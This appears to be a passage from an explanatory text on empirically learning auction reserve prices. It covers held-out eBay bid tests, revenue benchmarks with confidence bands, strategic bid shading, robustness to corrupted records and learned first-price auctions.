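Sellers can compare many more auctions by replaying recorded bids that they did not use for learning. Marla and colleagues did this with eBay auctions of Palm Pilots that opened at a dollar or less, so almost no values were hidden. They split the 1,652 bidder records at random, 70% for learning and 30% for testing, and repeated the split 1,000 times. In the learning part, they hid every bid below a chosen level, as a past reserve would have. They then tested each learned reserve on 20,000 simulated auctions, each with three bidders from the test part.

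The table shows the average revenue lost, as a share of what the best reserve price for the test auctions would earn. The Weibull column gives results for a standard method that assumes a Weibull distribution and fits it to the visible bids.

| Bids hidden below | Reserve learned from all bids | Robust reserve | Weibull fit | Old reserve kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $155 | 0.08% | 1.39% | 2.26% | 1.64% |
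| $199 | 0.08% | 1.68% | 1.52% | 10.84% |
| $219 | 0.08% | 0.63% | 1.05% | 27.73% |

With all the bids visible, about 1,150 records were enough to find an almost perfect reserve, so most of the loss in the other columns comes from the hidden values rather than the sample size. Among the rules with hidden values, the robust reserve did best in two of the three cases, and the Weibull fit was slightly better at $199.

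Marla and colleagues also looked at Palm Pilot auctions in which sellers had chosen higher opening bids. Keeping an opening bid of $150 would have lost only 0.04%, but keeping one of $240 would have lost 54%. In these auctions they had to guess how many bidders stayed away. With an opening bid of $50, a poor guess and a noisy density estimate led their method to lose 6.9%, twice as much as the Weibull fit. The MHR assumption was plausible for Palm Pilots, but the bids for Xbox consoles clearly violated it.

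These tests use the best reserve price for the test bids as their benchmark, which is narrower than the optimal auction. They also draw the three bidders at random, which removes any correlation between bids in the same auction. If bidders' values were correlated, another auction format might earn more, but that would not show up in these tests.

In a fitted simulation, the researcher estimates a smooth distribution from the raw bids and treats it as the true one. The researcher can then calculate the optimal revenue exactly, or an upper bound if there are several items, and measure how far any auction falls short. Marla and colleagues repeated their synthetic experiments this way and reached the same conclusions. But the measured gap is only as reliable as the fit. In their Palm Pilot data, the reserve that was optimal for the fitted distribution lost 0.76% on the recorded bids, so a simulated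 gap of 0.5% would not be meaningful. Errors in the values are worse, because they carry over into the simulation. The seller who doubled bids that were 60% of values would get a precise but wrong simulated optimum of 0.500.

A revenue benchmark is more useful when reported with its uncertainty. *Counterfactual Revenues in Ascending Auctions* constructs confidence bands for the expected revenue from reserve prices that the seller has never tried, and applies them to timber auctions. The bands cover all reserves at once, so their highest point is an upper limit, at the stated confidence level, on the expected revenue from any reserve. The method also produces a set of reserves that might be optimal. If a learned reserve lies outside that set, an evaluator can reject the hypothesis that it is optimal.

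### Bidders who influence what the seller learns

All of these methods assume that past bids were not meant to mislead the seller. Nedelec and colleagues explain why this assumption is more reasonable on eBay than in online advertising. An eBay buyer takes part in a few auctions and has no reason to care about later prices. In advertising, a few intermediaries bid for many companies and face the same seller billions of times a day. Even if the current auction is truthful, an intermediary may lower its bids now to get lower reserve prices later.

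Suppose one bidder has a new value, uniform on [0,1], in each of many second-price auctions. She has no rivals, and the seller sets the reserve from her past bids. If she bids truthfully, the seller sets the reserve at 1/2. She buys half the time, and per auction she gains 1/8 and pays 1/4 on average. If she always bids half her value, her bids look like values uniform on [0, 1/2], and the seller lowers the reserve to 1/4. She still buys whenever her value is at least 1/2, but now pays only 1/4 per purchase. Her average gain per auction doubles to 1/4, and the seller's average revenue halves to 1/8. Until the seller lowers the reserve, she wins nothing, because her bids never exceed 1/2, and she loses the average gain of 1/8 per auction that she would have made by bidding truthfully. She therefore comes out ahead if the lower reserve lasts longer than the seller took to learn it.

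Testing on held-out bids would not reveal that a bidder is bidding half her value, because her held-out bids are halved too. The seller would conclude that the optimal revenue is 1/8 and that the auction earns all of it. One defence is to set each bidder's reserve price using only the other bidders' bids, but this requires other bidders with similar values.

Bidding software can have a similar effect without anyone planning it. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) simulated sellers whose programs learned by trial and error how much to bid for the top advertising position. Raising the reserve had little effect until it reached the programs' usual bids. The programs then learned to bid below it, and the platform's revenue dropped sharply. Low bids were attractive because the simulated platform had to show one of the products for free if no bid met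 the reserve.

Auctions that are only approximately truthful add to the problem, because they reward misreporting even in a single auction. *MIRT* (Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier neural auctions that arrange advertisements and ordinary posts in a social media feed. In simulations, advertisers could gain more than 10% of their utility by misreporting. Like AMenuNet, the paper's own method is exactly truthful, because the transformer that proposes possible feeds does not take the bids as input. It aims to maximise the total value created, not revenue. JTransNet, like the earlier neural auctions, is only approximately truthful, and its one-month test may have been too short for advertisers to discover profitable misreports.

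### Corrupted data

Some records are wrong because of fraud, software errors or bids from people who never intended to pay. A few such records can ruin empirical revenue maximisation. Suppose 99% of the recorded values are uniform on [0,1] and the other 1% are fake values of 1,000. A price of 1,000 appears to earn an average of 10 per buyer, so the method chooses that price, which no real buyer will accept.

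In *Robust Learning of Optimal Auctions*, Guo, Jordan and Zampetakis (2021) assume that corruption changes the probability that a value falls below any given level by at most α. Their algorithm builds the lowest distribution consistent with all the MHR or regular distributions this close to the corrupted one, then runs Myerson's auction for it. Underestimating values is safe here for the same reason as in the single-item sampling theorems.

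For a single bidder, the loss is at most proportional to α for MHR distributions and to √α for regular ones. With 1% corruption, and ignoring constants, that is 1% of the optimal revenue for MHR distributions and 10% for regular ones. The bounds differ because of how often the best price sells. For an MHR distribution, it sells at least 37% of the time, so an error of 0.01 in that probability hardly matters. For a regular distribution, it may sell less than 1% of the time, and the seller cannot tell such rare buyers from fake ones. A price that sells with probability √α, here 10%, is safer. Because the revenue curve is concave, this price loses at most 10% compared with a best price that sells less often, and an error of 0.01 in its sale probability costs about another 10%.

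Guo, Jordan and Zampetakis prove that no algorithm can improve on these rates by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Collecting more data does not help if the share of corrupted records stays the same. The guarantee also requires the seller to know a limit on α, which the seller cannot learn from the data alone.

### Learning auctions that are not truthful

Many advertising exchanges use first-price auctions, in which bidders shade their bids by design. A program that learns such an auction cannot simply feed values into it, because every change to the rules changes how people bid. Ho, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design*, train one set of networks to choose the allocation and another to bid. Winners pay their own bids. The program alternates between two tasks:

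1. It trains the bidding networks until none of them can gain from a small change of strategy.
2. It estimates how their strategies would respond to a change in the rules, and adjusts the auction to raise revenue. To do this cheaply, it solves a slightly altered version of the bidding game and compares the two solutions.

There may be several equilibria, so the method starts from an ordinary first-price auction and changes the rules gradually, which keeps the simulated bidders near the same equilibrium.

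| Two bidders | Learned pay-your-bid auction | Truthful benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One item, both uniform on [0,1] | 0.404 | 0.417 (optimum) |
| One item, uniform on [0, 4/3] and [0, 4/5] | 0.435 | 0.453 (optimum) |
| Two items, uniform on [0,1] | 0.842 | 0.878 (GemNet) |

The learned auctions earn 96% to 97% of the benchmarks. In the first case, a first-price auction with a reserve of 1/2 would also earn the benchmark revenue of 0.417 in equilibrium, so making winners pay their bids does not explain the shortfall. With two items, the learned auction earns only 1% more than item-wise Myerson.

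The revelation principle implies that the equilibrium revenue of a pay-your-bid auction cannot exceed the BIC optimum. The tighter bound of 0.892 for two items applies only to DSIC auctions, so revenue above 0.892 from a non-truthful auction would not necessarily indicate an error. The revenue figures depend on the simulated bidders having reached an equilibrium. If a simulated bidder could still gain by bidding less, the revenue figure would be as misleading as it is for a truthful auction with undetected regret. Ho and colleagues tested their auctions only on simulated bidders, and real advertisers may reach a different equilibrium or none.
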